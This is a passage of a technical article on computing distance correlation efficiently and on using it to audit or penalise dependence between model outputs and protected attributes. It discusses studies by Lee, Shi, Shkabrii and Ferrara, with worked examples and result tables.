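|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 500 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

At 1,000 dimensions, the projection test detected the dependence no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate, while the direct method still detected it every time. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions mixes the five useful coordinates with 995 useless ones, and 50 directions are too few to compensate. Projections therefore suit a classifier with ten output probabilities much better than an embedding with a thousand numbers.

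Projections are also better for testing whether variables are dependent than for measuring how strongly. If the variables are independent, so are all their projections, and the choice of directions adds little noise in a large sample. If they are dependent, some directions show much more of the dependence than others. This variation shrinks only with a larger K, the number of projections, and not with more records.

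#### Subsampling

The simplest approximation is to analyse a random subset. Using 10,000 of 100,000 records cuts the work by a factor of 100. The bias-corrected estimate of V² is still right on average, but the test loses power. For yes-or-no decisions with equal groups and a 50% approval rate, the smallest significant gap in approval rates rises from 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points. This loss of power may be acceptable if a 2-point gap is too small to matter for the audit. Small groups need more care, since a group that makes up 1% of the data would have only about 100 members in the subset.

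#### Averaging over batches

Another option is to divide the records into batches, calculate V² in each, and average the results. With 100,000 records in batches of 1,000, this takes 100 million distances per variable instead of 10 billion. Training code often works this way because it already processes data in small batches.

The average is not the value for the full sample. With the plug-in estimate, it is too high by an amount that depends on the batch size and not on the total number of records. Edelmann, Fokianos and Pitsillou (2017), in *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation*, give the exact average of the plug-in V² in samples of size m:

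[(m−1)(m−2)²·V² + 2(m−1)²·γ − (m−1)(m−2)·αβ] / m³,

where α and β are the average distances on each variable and γ is the average product of the two distances. In the five-age population, V² is 0.448, α is 1.6, β is 1.76 and γ is 3.36. The formula gives:

| Batch size | Average plug-in V² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.464 |
| 1,000 | 0.450 |
| Whole population | 0.448 |

Adding more batches of ten would only make the average vary less around 0.600. The error matters most when there is little or no leak. In the earlier example of two equal groups with evenly spread scores, averaging the plug-in R² over batches of 100 would give an R of about 0.13 even if nothing leaks, whether the audit covers a thousand records or a million.

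The bias-corrected estimate solves this for V². For R², it is better to average V² and the two distance variances separately over the batches and then divide once, because an average of ratios is not the ratio of averages.

Even the corrected average ignores every pair of records in different batches, so it is noisier than the full calculation. Huang and Huo's variance formula allows a comparison with subsampling. Splitting 100,000 records into batches of 1,000 requires calculating as many distances as using one subset of 10,000. If nothing leaks, the two estimates have nearly the same standard error, about ten times that of the full calculation. If there is a clear leak, the batch average is more precise because it uses all the records. The spread of the batch values also provides a standard error without shuffling.

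The batches must be random. If a file lists scans hospital by hospital, a batch of consecutive scans may come entirely from one hospital, and comparisons within it can't reveal that the model's output differs between hospitals.

### When the data keep changing

Some uses of distance correlation require many calculations on slightly different data. In *Shapes are not enough*, a particle-physics study, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) altered simulated collision events to mislead a classifier while keeping the correlations between the events' features almost unchanged. Their program tried many small changes to individual values and checked the correlations after each one.

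With Pearson correlation, Bechtle and colleagues' program could update the previous result after each candidate change, so the work per change was proportional to the number of features, d. With distance correlation, it recalculated everything, and the work was proportional to d²n², where n is the number of events. For 30 features and 2,500 events, that means about 2.7 billion products of distances per change. They therefore limited the distance-correlation study to 2,500 altered events for training and 1,000 for testing. Because the smaller sample also affected the results, they had to repeat the Pearson version with equally few events.

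They knew of no comparable way to update distance correlation. It can't be as cheap as the Pearson update, but the three-sum formula does allow an exact one. Suppose record i's value on one feature changes from x_i to x′. Only that record's distances on that feature change. For every other record k, let

δ_k = |x′ − x_k| − |x_i − x_k|.

Then D changes by 2Σ δ_k·b_ik, where b_ik is the distance between records i and k on the other feature. Each row sum a_k changes by δ_k, and a_i changes by Σ δ_k. Updating V² for one pair of features therefore takes about n steps, and updating every pair that includes the changed feature takes about dn. In this study that would be roughly 70,000 distance products per change, compared with 2.7 billion. Since each feature is a single number, even a full recalculation with the fast method would have taken much less computation than the one the study used.

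Not every calculation has such a shortcut. One conditional version of distance correlation takes work proportional to n³.

### Software

The *energy* package for R remains the reference implementation. Rizzo and Szekely (2024) released version 1.7-12 in August. Its general functions store full distance tables, but *dcor2d* uses a fast method when both variables are single numbers. For larger samples of variables with several dimensions, the R packages *estats* and *dcortools* compute distances without storing the tables.

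The most complete Python option is *dcor*. PyPI lists version 0.7 and describes the project as actively developed, and piwheels dates that release to January 17, 2026. The package uses a fast method by default when both variables are single numbers. *distance_correlation* returns the plug-in R, and *u_distance_correlation_sqr* returns the bias-corrected R². In Ramos-Carreño and Torrecilla's comparison on samples of up to 1,000 records, *dcor* was faster than the other Python packages and *energy*, but slower than *dcortools* above 250 records.

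The Python package *hyppo* covers many independence tests besides distance correlation. Ramos-Carreño and Torrecilla list it among the packages that include the merge-sort method, and *Unifying Pairwise Interactions in Complex Dynamics* (2022) used it to compute the plug-in and bias-corrected estimates.

You can use the five applicants to check quickly which version of the statistic a function returns. For ages 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 and scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the plug-in R is 0.516, the plug-in R² is 0.266, and the bias-corrected R² is −0.41. Because some scores repeat, the example also tests how the function handles ties.

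The sample sizes below are rough guides for an ordinary computer.

| Output and sensitive variable | Records | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One score, one number | Up to 100,000 | Merge-sort method with a permutation test |
| One score, one number | Over 100,000 | Merge-sort method with the chi-square test, or an hour or more of shuffling |
| One score, categories | Any | One sort, then new group sums for each shuffle |
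| Several numbers on either side | Up to 10,000 | Full distance tables, reused for every shuffle |
| Several numbers on either side | 10,000 to 100,000 | Distances in blocks with the chi-square test, or a permutation test on a random subset |
| Up to about 100 numbers on either side | Over 100,000 | Random projections |
| Hundreds of numbers or more | Over 100,000 | Bias-corrected averages over random batches |

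## How has it been used on protected attributes?

Much of the work on distance covariance and protected attributes is about training fairer models, not auditing finished ones. Researchers add a training penalty, so that training minimises

prediction loss + λ · V²(output, protected attribute),

where λ sets how much accuracy they will give up for less dependence. They then usually judge the finished model by another measure, such as the gap between groups in positive predictions. A good result shows that distance covariance is useful to minimise. It is weaker evidence about audits, because a penalty only has to push training in the right direction, while an auditor needs a number that people can interpret.

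### Penalties on representations and outputs

*Fair Representation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Learning Fair Representations via Distance Correlation Minimization* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) both penalised a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input before making a prediction. Huang and Liu (2024) explain in *Bridging Fairness Gaps* that both methods relied on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns compressed representations under assumptions about their distribution. Liu's group assumed normal distributions to calculate the population V² from a formula, which becomes impractical for images.

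Huang and Liu instead penalise the model's output and use the plug-in estimate, which needs no such assumption. (For equalised odds they use a conditional version.) They also add a multiple of the current V² to λ after each pass through the data. Since the plug-in estimate is never negative, λ can only go up. Because the estimate is also biased upward, λ will keep rising even if the output leaks nothing.

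On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Huang and Liu trained a network to predict whether a face carried the label "attractive". The distance-covariance penalty cut the gap between men and women in positive predictions from 39.7 to 24.1 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80.6%. On another set of face images, where the task was to predict age and the protected attribute was race, the gap fell from 25.7 to 9.9 points and accuracy from 82.2% to 78.1%. FERMI, a rival penalty based on a form of mutual information, did slightly better on that second set, with a gap of 9.6 points and 80.1% accuracy. But the distance-covariance penalty added only one minute to a 45-minute training run on CelebA, while FERMI took over six hours.

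Penalising a measure of dependence doesn't produce independence, because training balances the penalty against the prediction loss. The 24-point gap that remained on CelebA is an example.

In *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) use distance correlation to make the parts of a network's representation independent of one another, in order to confine sensitive information to one part. This doesn't measure a leak, since a low distance correlation between the parts doesn't show that any of them is independent of the protected attribute.

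### Leaks that only a combination of attributes reveals

A model can satisfy demographic parity for sex and for ethnicity separately and still treat some combinations of the two very differently. Lee and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, a term from earlier work.

For a simple case, code sex as 0 or 1 and ethnicity as 0 or 1, and suppose all four combinations are equally common. A lender approves applicants whose two codes match and refuses everyone else:

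| | Ethnicity 0 | Ethnicity 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex 0 | 100% approved | 0% | 50% |
| Sex 1 | 0% | 100% approved | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Half of each sex and half of each ethnicity get approval, so the distance correlation between the decision and either attribute is R = 0. But the two attributes together completely determine the decision. An auditor who tests each attribute separately will miss this dependence, however large the sample.

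#### Concatenated distance covariance

The simplest solution is to treat the two codes as one variable with two coordinates. Lee and colleagues call the result concatenated distance covariance. It is ordinary distance covariance between the output and a list of all the protected attributes, so it is zero only if the output is independent of every combination of them.

In the example, the four subgroups lie at the corners of a square. Two people at neighbouring corners are 1 apart and always get different decisions, while two at opposite corners are √2 apart and always get the same decision. The average distance between two random people is 0.854 on the attributes and 0.5 on the decision, and the average product of the two distances is 0.5. Because everyone has the same average distance to the rest of the population, V² is the average product minus the product of the averages, or 0.5 − 0.854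 × 0.5 = 0.073. Normalising gives R = 0.53.

This result depends on using the straight-line distance. If the auditor added the difference in sex to the difference in ethnicity, opposite corners would be 2 apart instead of √2, and V² would equal the sum of the two separate values, which is 0. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for samples, in which the concatenated distance covariance equals the sum of the separate distance covariances plus a joint term. That term comes entirely from the difference between the straight-line and summed distances.

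#### Joint distance covariance

The other measure that Lee and colleagues test is joint distance covariance, which Chakraborty and Zhang introduced in 2019. For an output Ŷ and two attributes S₁ and S₂, it is

V²(Ŷ, S₁) + V²(Ŷ, S₂) + V²(S₁, S₂) + a three-way term.

The three-way term is the average product of all three centred distances, with their signs reversed. In the example, each centred distance is either ½ or −½, and this product is always ⅛. The first three terms are zero, so the joint distance covariance is also ⅛.

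The term V²(S₁, S₂) is a problem for an audit because it does not depend on the model. If sex and ethnicity are related in the population, joint distance covariance is positive even for a model that gives everybody the same score. Concatenated distance covariance would correctly be 0 for that model.

#### Coding the categories

The coding of the attributes affects the size of the result. All the rows below describe the same lender:

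| Coding of the attributes | V² | R |
|---|---|---|
| Sex 0 or 1, ethnicity 0 or 1 | 0.073 | 0.53 |
| Sex 0 or 10, ethnicity 0 or 1 | 0.119 | 0.22 |
| Four subgroups, every two at distance 1 | 0.125 | 0.76 |

In the second row, sex dominates the distances, as income did in the earlier example with age, which hides most of the effect of the combination. The third row treats the subgroups as four unrelated categories, a natural choice if the auditor cares about all of them equally. To do this with a continuous attribute, the auditor must first divide it into bands.

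Lee and colleagues give each ethnicity its own yes-or-no column, but use a single column for sex. Two people of different ethnicities are therefore √2 apart, while two people of different sexes are 1 apart. In the example, this mismatch would change R only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51.

Combining attributes also produces small subgroups. As with any small group, a serious disparity in one of them may barely affect V².

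### Recidivism and motor insurance

Lee and colleagues tried the bias-corrected estimates of both measures as training penalties on two datasets. The first was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended within two years. The protected attributes were sex, ethnicity (four categories), and age (continuous), and all three were among the model's inputs.

The second dataset had 100,000 motor-insurance policies, each covering up to a year in 2009 and 2010. The model predicted how many property-damage claims each policyholder would make. The protected attributes were sex and region of residence, with ten regions, since region can be a proxy for race or wealth. The model took neither as an input, because EU law prohibits insurers from using sex to set prices. A penalty needs these attributes only during training.

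#### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Lee and colleagues chose λ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than distance covariance. This divergence compares each subgroup's distribution of predictions with the overall distribution and averages the differences, weighting each subgroup by its share of the data. As they define it, it is the mutual information between the prediction and the subgroup. They divided age into three bands to calculate it.

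They rejected p-values for this purpose because p-values are sensitive to sample size, which could make the penalty excessive. They also rejected the share of the variance in predictions that lies between subgroup averages, because it misses other differences in distribution, but they still reported it.

These are their results for COMPAS on validation data with the concatenated penalty, averaged over ten training runs. The last column measures prediction error.

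| λ | V² | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Variance between subgroups | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0133 | 0.194 | 34% | 0.2152 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.050 | 22% | 0.2169 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.032 | 17% | 0.2193 |
| 40 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 12% | 0.2215 |
| 80 | 0.0004 | 0.021 | 9% | 0.2239 |

At λ = 10, V² is 94% lower than without a penalty, which on its own would make the leak look nearly gone, but subgroup averages still account for 22% of the variance in predictions. Beyond λ = 40, V² stays the same to four decimal places while the other two measures keep improving. Small subgroups may be part of the reason, since they affect V² less than they affect the other measures.

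On COMPAS, the joint distance covariance never fell below about 0.006 with the joint penalty, because age and ethnicity are related in the data and changing the model cannot alter that. Strengthening the joint penalty above λ = 40 also made the Jensen–Shannon divergence slightly worse. At lower strengths, the joint penalty gave more accurate predictions than the concatenated penalty for the same divergence. The concatenated penalty was better on the insurance data, where sex and region appear to be unrelated.

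#### Results on held-out data

The next table shows the final models with and without the concatenated penalty, on data that Lee and colleagues had set aside for testing.

| Model | V² | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Variance between subgroups | Accuracy or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no penalty | 0.0113 | 0.188 | 25% | 66.3% correct |
| COMPAS, λ = 25 | 0.0010 | 0.030 | 9% | 63.2% correct |
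| Insurance, no penalty | 0.00101 | 0.028 | 8.1% | deviance 0.545 |
| Insurance, λ = 40 | 0.00006 | 0.002 | 0.6% | deviance 0.549 |

Deviance measures the error of predicted claim counts, so lower is better. The insurance model lost little accuracy, while the COMPAS model lost three percentage points. The V² values for the two datasets are not comparable because one model outputs a probability and the other a claim rate, and the protected attributes differ.

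Some disparities remained on COMPAS among the youngest and oldest defendants. Only 71 of the roughly 5,000 people in the training data were over 65, so the penalty was based on little data from that age group.

Lee and colleagues then audited the finished COMPAS models by testing them for independence. All the p-values were close to zero, so the penalised models still leaked. The researchers had expected this because they had chosen λ to balance fairness against accuracy. The test on the joint measure would probably have rejected independence even without a leak, since it also detects the relation between age and ethnicity, which the concatenated test does not.

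Of the penalty studies described here, the one by Lee and colleagues comes closest to an audit with distance correlation. But it reports squared distance covariance (V²) rather than distance correlation (R), which makes it hard to judge how strong the remaining dependence is. Huang and Liu judged their finished models by gaps in predictions.

### Penalising the internal representation

*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) penalises a network's internal representation instead of its output, because a penalty on the output applies only to one particular model. Developers often keep the representation and train a new final layer, or head, on it, and the new head can use any sensitive information the representation still contains.

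If a representation is exactly independent of a protected attribute, so is every output that a head computes from it. In practice some dependence remains, and a head might amplify it. Shi and colleagues prove a limit on how much. For a protected attribute with two groups, let p be the share of people in one group and let h be the new head. Then

gap between the groups' average outputs ≤ M · V / (2p(1−p)),

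where V is the distance covariance between the representation and the attribute, and M measures how sharply h can vary.

When the representation is a single number r, the bound follows from the earlier formula for approval rates. Let a(t) and b(t) be the shares of the two groups with r above t. The gap between the groups' average outputs is ∫ h′(t)[a(t) − b(t)] dt, where h′ is the slope of h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap is at most √∫h′(t)² dt times √∫[a(t) − b(t)]² dt. The first factor is M, and the second is V/(2p(1−p)).

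The earlier example of two groups with equal average scores shows that the bound can be exact. Everyone in group A had a score of 0.5, and group B was split between 0.3 and 0.7, with V = 0.158. Suppose a new head outputs the distance between a person's score and 0.5, capped at 0.2. The average output is 0 for group A and 0.2 for group B. M is √0.4, or 0.632, so the bound is 0.632 × 0.158/0.5 = 0.2, which equals the gap between the groups.

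Steeper heads weaken the guarantee. With equal groups and V = 0.01, a head that returns a representation between 0 and 1 can have a gap of at most 2 percentage points. A head that climbs from 0 to 1 over a range of 0.01 has M = 10, so the limit is 20 points. For a hard threshold, M is infinite and the bound alone doesn't limit the gap, so Shi and colleagues approximate the threshold with a smoother function and add a term for the error. Small groups also weaken the bound. If one group makes up 5% of the population, the 2-point limit becomes 10.5 points.

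Shrinking the representation doesn't help either. Dividing every number in it by 100 divides V by 10, but a new head can undo the shrinkage with a steeper slope, which multiplies M by 10. The training objective partly discourages such shrinking by also rewarding a high distance covariance between the representation and the true label.

#### What happened after retraining

Shi and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. They trained a representation and a head together, using a penalty conditional on the true label, then froze the representation, discarded the head and trained a new one with no fairness penalty. The table gives the largest gap between two groups' approval rates at any threshold, in percentage points. For occupations, which have 28 classes, the figure is a kind of average over the classes.

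| Task and protected attribute | Ordinary model | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 12.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Bank deposit, age under 25 or not | 11.3 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Occupation from biography, gender | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets, dialect | 39.9 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Wavy hair in photographs, gender | 48.1 | 18.0 | 19.5 |

The large improvements remained after retraining, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The small improvement on occupations did not remain. For income and bank deposits, the ordinary model was a logistic regression rather than a network of the same design, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. These experiments also don't test the bound, because Shi and colleagues did not calculate it for the trained models.

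Shi and colleagues compared penalising the model's representation with penalising its output, and neither was clearly better. On the occupation data, with the same penalty weight, accuracy was 77.9% with the representation penalty and 64.8% with the output penalty. But the same weight doesn't mean the same strength, and the output penalty also produced a smaller gap between men and women in the share of each occupation that the model identified correctly, at 5.1 points compared with 9.0. In a separate test, they strengthened the representation penalty until accuracy fell to 62.3%, and that gap was still 8.8 points. At similar accuracy, then, the output penalty did better on this measure, although it did worse on the largest gap at any threshold.

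Protecting several attributes at once was harder. For wavy hair, the largest gap between men and women was 18.0 points when the penalty covered only gender and 29.4 points when it also covered hair colour and skin tone. Shi and colleagues checked each attribute separately, so their results don't show whether the model treats combinations of the three fairly.

### A similar bound from HSIC

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence with kernels, which are functions that score how similar two records are. Distance covariance is a special case of HSIC with a kernel built from distances. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses HSIC to divide a representation into two parts. The prediction head receives only the part that should be independent of the protected attribute, while the other part collects sensitive information.

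Their bound applies to heads that are linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The largest gap between any two groups' average outputs, before their conversion to probabilities, is at most

c · B · √(K·d) · √HSIC,

where B is the largest weight in the head, K is the number of classes, d is the number of dimensions that the head uses, and c depends on the group sizes. For two equal groups c is 2.8, and if one of two groups makes up 5% of the population it is 14.9.

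Shkabrii and colleagues calculated their bound on trained models. It was 2.0 times the actual gap on income data and 2.4 times on CelebA, which is tight enough to be informative. On COMPAS, it was 14.3 times the actual gap. They used four subgroups by sex and age there, and the smallest was 5% of the data.

The HSIC in this bound uses linear kernels, so it depends only on covariances and is zero whenever the groups have the same average representation. It can limit the gap in average outputs from a linear head, but it can't rule out a difference in spread, which the bound by Shi and colleagues can limit. During training, Shkabrii and colleagues use a different kernel for the representation that does detect differences in spread.

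#### The price in accuracy

Parity also limits accuracy. In each group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the true share of positives by no more than the model's error rate in that group. If the true shares differ by Δπ between the two groups and the predicted shares differ by ΔDP, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least Δπ − ΔDP. Shkabrii and colleagues take this result from Zhao and Gordon.

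The shares of men and women labelled "attractive" in CelebA differ by 40.0 points. Shkabrii and colleagues reduced the gap in predicted shares from 52.8 to 18.3 points, so the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 21.7 points. Reducing the gap only to 40 points would not have required any additional errors. When they varied only the difference in labelled shares, from 5 to 45 points, the loss in average precision (a measure of accuracy) grew from 0.9 to 6.7 points.

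### When scores bunch together

The COMPAS results in *FAIRSPLIT* show how misleading an average over all thresholds can be. Shkabrii and colleagues report three gaps between subgroups, each for the pair of subgroups where it is largest:

| Gap in percentage points | Ordinary model | FAIRSPLIT |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all thresholds | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| At a threshold of 0.5 | 35.2 | 16.8 |
| At the worst threshold | 58.8 | 32.9 |

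The average gap across thresholds nearly disappears, but a court that used a threshold of 0.5 would still classify one subgroup as high-risk much more often than another. Both can be true only if the large gaps fall within a narrow range of thresholds, which happens when most scores are close together.

Distance covariance has the same weakness, because V² also gives every threshold equal weight. With a worst gap of 32.9 points and an average gap of 1.2, the typical gap an auditor would calculate from V is at most about 6 points. A training penalty on V² can encourage bunching, because moving every score halfway towards the average halves V². This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a lender or court could restore every original gap by moving its threshold.

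Moving all the scores closer together in this way doesn't change R or a V² calculated from ranks. An auditor who suspects a developer trained a model with a distance-covariance penalty should therefore report V, one of these two measures, and the gap at the threshold in use.

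## How can an audit allow for legitimate differences?

Distance correlation also responds to dependence that arises only because groups differ in something the model may legitimately use. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for engineering jobs, and 70 applicants in group 1 and 30 in group 0 hold a professional licence. A model shortlists 80% of licence holders and 20% of everyone else, regardless of group.

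The shortlist then includes 62 people from group 1 and 38 from group 0. The distance correlation between decision and group is R = 0.24, with a p-value of about 0.001. This is a real leak, but the employer can reply that two applicants with the same licence status have the same chance of being shortlisted.

To check that reply, an auditor has to treat the licence as a permitted factor, Q, and test whether the output Ŷ is independent of the attribute A among people with the same value of Q (Ŷ ⊥ A | Q). Equalised odds is the special case in which Q is the true label. The same question comes up with nuisance variables, for example when one hospital treats sicker patients than another.

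### Separate calculations for each stratum

The simplest method is to divide the data by the permitted factor and calculate distance correlation within each part, or stratum. In the licence example, R is 0 among licence holders and 0 among everyone else. The two models in the invented lending example show how different the plain and stratified results can be:

| | R, all applicants | R, repayers only | R, defaulters only |
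|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Model 1 leaks age only in the plain calculation, and Model 2 only within the strata.

To get one p-value, the auditor can add up V² over the strata and compare the total with the totals from shuffled data. Group labels must be shuffled only within strata, so that licence holders swap labels only with other licence holders. Shuffling everyone together would also destroy the link between group and licence, which the test should preserve.

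The way the strata are weighted can hide a leak in a rare one. Shi and colleagues weight each true label by the fourth power of its share of the data, because their estimate averages over sets of four records with the same label. The weighted sum is zero only if there is no leak within any label. But if 10% of borrowers default, defaulters get a weight of only about 0.00015, or 0.1⁴/(0.1⁴ + 0.9⁴), so even a severe leak among them barely affects the total. An auditor can instead weight the strata by their shares of the data or report each one separately.

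Strata work well for one or two factors with few values. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 strata, so with 10,000 applicants the strata would average about ten people each. In *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012) note that the sample size such methods need rises dramatically with the number of factors. If an auditor divides a continuous factor such as income into broad bands, older people may still earn more than younger people in the same band, and a model that uses only income will then seem to leak age.

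### Conditional distance covariance

*Conditional Distance Correlation* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure that does not require dividing the permitted factor, Q, into fixed bands. For each value u of Q, it computes D²(u), the squared distance covariance between Ŷ and A among people with Q = u. D²(u) is zero only if Ŷ and A are independent at that value. Averaging D²(u) over all values, with weights that are positive wherever Q occurs, gives a number that is zero only if Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given Q. Each D²(u) is non-negative, so leaks at different values of Q cannot cancel out.

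Few people in a sample have exactly the same income or experience, so the sample version borrows from neighbours. It takes each record in turn as a reference point and gives every record k a weight ω_k, which is largest for records with a similar value of Q. The weights add up to 1. With a_jk and b_jk for the distances between records j and k on the attribute and the output,

D²(u) = Σ a_jk·b_jk·ω_j·ω_k + (Σ a_jk·ω_j·ω_k)(Σ b_jk·ω_j·ω_k) − 2 Σ a_jk·b_jl·ω_j·ω_k·ω_l.

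This is the expected-distance formula for V² with weighted averages in place of ordinary ones.

The auditor has to choose a bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall as Q moves away from the reference point. If the bandwidth is too wide, the calculation treats applicants with two and ten years of experience as equally experienced, and a legitimate difference looks like a leak. If it is too narrow, each D²(u) depends on a handful of people. In Huang and Liu's version, which they used as a training penalty for equalised odds, the average over u weights each value by the fourth power of its density, so a point where Q is half as common gets one-sixteenth of the weight.

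The *cdcsis* package for R includes the measure and a test based on it (Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Package {cdcsis}*).

An ordinary permutation test doesn't work with a continuous permitted factor, because there are no strata to shuffle within. A local bootstrap can replace it by drawing a record's new values from other records with a similar Q. Zhang and Suzuki (2023), in *Extending Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion for Testing Conditional Independence*, use this method with a kernel-based measure. They say that existing tests commonly perform poorly with many permitted factors, and report that theirs performs better.

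### Partial distance correlation

Partial distance correlation needs no strata and no bandwidth. Székely and Rizzo modelled it on ordinary partial correlation, which measures the linear association that remains between two variables after removing the part that a third variable accounts for. They treat each U-centred table of distances as one long list of numbers. From the tables for Ŷ and A, they subtract the multiple of Q's table that fits best, and then measure how closely the two remainders agree. The result depends only on three ordinary distance correlations:

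R*(Ŷ, A; Q) = [R²(Ŷ, A) − R²(Ŷ, Q)·R²(A, Q)] / √[(1 − R⁴(Ŷ, Q))(1 − R⁴(A, Q))].

For a sample, the bias-corrected R² replaces each R² in this formula. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is on the scale of R², not R. The merge-sort method applies when all three variables are single numbers.

In the licence example, R is 0.24 between decision and group, 0.6 between decision and licence, and 0.4 between group and licence. The numerator of the partial distance correlation is 0.24² − 0.6² × 0.4² = 0, so the partial distance correlation is 0, which is the right answer.

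#### Why zero does not mean conditional independence

Székely and Rizzo point out that zero partial distance correlation is not equivalent to conditional independence, and they give a counterexample in each direction. In the first, two variables are each the sum of a shared standard normal variable and a separate one. The two are independent given the shared variable, but their partial distance correlation is 0.0242. In the second, two of three normal variables are dependent given the third, but their partial distance correlation is exactly 0. Their ordinary partial correlation is only −0.025, so the problem may seem negligible.

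It isn't always. The formula compares squared quantities, so it ignores the direction of each association. Suppose the employer in the licence example switches to another model:

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed, group 1 | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| Licensed, group 0 | 30 | 25 (83%) |
| Unlicensed, group 1 | 30 | 11 (37%) |
| Unlicensed, group 0 | 70 | 29 (41%) |

Licence holders from group 1 are 33 percentage points less likely to be shortlisted than those from group 0. The distance correlation is 0.08 between decision and group, 0.2 between decision and licence, and 0.4 between group and licence. Since 0.08² = 0.2² × 0.4², the partial distance correlation between decision and group, controlling for licence, is exactly 0 despite this gap.

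The licence gap alone would have put group 1 ahead by 8 points on the shortlist, but group 1 is 8 points behind. Squaring makes the two cases look the same. The ordinary partial correlation keeps the sign and is −0.18.

### CONDOR, an audit for rankings

A more elaborate method comes from a doctoral thesis, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. It includes a method called CONDOR, developed with three co-authors, for auditors who can see a ranking, the protected attributes and the task-relevant features, but cannot query the system that produced the ranking. CONDOR treats all the task-relevant features as permitted factors. It has five steps:

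1. Build three tables of similarities between people, one each for the permitted factors, the attributes and the ranking (K_Q, K_A and K_Ŷ). For numbers, the similarity is a Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²). For categories, it falls with the number of categories on which two people differ.
2. Remove what the permitted factors predict. With n people, compute M = I − K_Q(K_Q + nεI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small number, by default 0.001. Then replace K_A with K̃_A = M·K_A·M, and do the same for the ranking.
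3. Turn the remaining similarities into distances: D̃_jk = K̃_jj + K̃_kk − 2K̃_jk.
4. Double-centre both tables of distances.
5. Multiply matching entries, add up the products, and normalise as for R². The result lies between 0 and 1, and Ferrara calls it the Protected Attribution Score.

The second step is in effect a regression. A kernel implicitly describes each person by a long list of features, and the similarity between two people is the dot product of their lists. Multiplying by M subtracts from each feature the value that a flexible regression on the permitted factors would predict. K̃_A and K̃_Ŷ therefore contain similarities between residuals.

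#### The conditional randomisation test

CONDOR gets its p-value from a conditional randomisation test. The auditor keeps the permitted factors and the ranking fixed, and fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts the attribute from the permitted factors. The auditor then repeatedly draws new attributes for everyone from that model and recalculates the score after each draw. In the licence example, each licence holder would have a 70% chance of being assigned to group 1 in every draw, and everyone else a 30% chance. The redrawn attributes keep their link with the licence but have no other link with the ranking.

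The p-value is the share of draws that score at least as high as the real data. Ferrara used 1,000 draws and did not add 1 to the numerator and denominator of that share.

If the model for the attribute is correct, this test has the right false-alarm rate with any score, not only CONDOR's. The choice of score affects only the test's power. But a poor model for the attribute can cause false alarms. For example, if age rises and then falls with some permitted factor, a model that allows only a straight line will draw unrealistic ages.

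#### Results

Ferrara's synthetic tests used 1,000 people, first with five task features and two protected attributes, then with ten features and five attributes. The ranking came from a weighted mix of the features and attributes, plus noise. CONDOR found no leak when the attributes had zero weight and found one when they had a positive weight, as a good test should.

Two of the three rival methods gave false alarms. Partial distance correlation reported a leak almost everywhere, including in rankings that used only task features. Székely and Rizzo's counterexample would lead us to expect this, because partial distance correlation can be positive under conditional independence, and a large enough sample will make that positive value statistically significant. KCI, the kernel test by Zhang and colleagues, gave two false alarms in the larger setup. The third method, based on mutual information,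 did about as well as CONDOR here but gave erratic results on real data.

One of KCI's other reported failures is hard to interpret because the thesis is inconsistent about the setting that links task features to attributes. A value of 1 makes them independent in the description of the data, but in the discussion of the results it means that the task features contain all the information in the attributes. If a ranking uses the attributes, detecting a leak at that value is correct under the first definition and wrong under the second.

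Ferrara also built rankings from the COMPAS data and from Adult, a set of census records, and included a control in which random noise replaced the protected attribute. CONDOR found no leak in the control, but KCI and partial distance correlation did. Their detections are odd because a correctly calibrated test should flag an unrelated random variable only about 5% of the time. It is unclear from the thesis whether the noise also went into the mixed rankings. If it did, some of these detections would have been correct.

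For a fully realistic trial, Ferrara used the recorded outcome in each of five datasets as the ranking. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race in Adult showed what the thesis classifies as direct influence. The outcome in Adult is whether a person has a high income, so this result concerns incomes in the census data, not the behaviour of an algorithm. Income and race remained related after allowing for 12 other recorded features. A relevant factor missing from the records could produce the same result. So could an unrecorded cause of both education and income, such as family connections, because people from different groups with the same education may have different connections.

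#### Cost

Multiplying two n-by-n tables, where n is the number of people, takes about n³ steps, and CONDOR repeats this for every redrawn attribute. Auditing ten times as many people therefore takes about a thousand times as much work. For all 48,842 people in the Adult dataset, a single table takes 19 GB of memory. Ferrara suggests standard approximations that avoid full tables.

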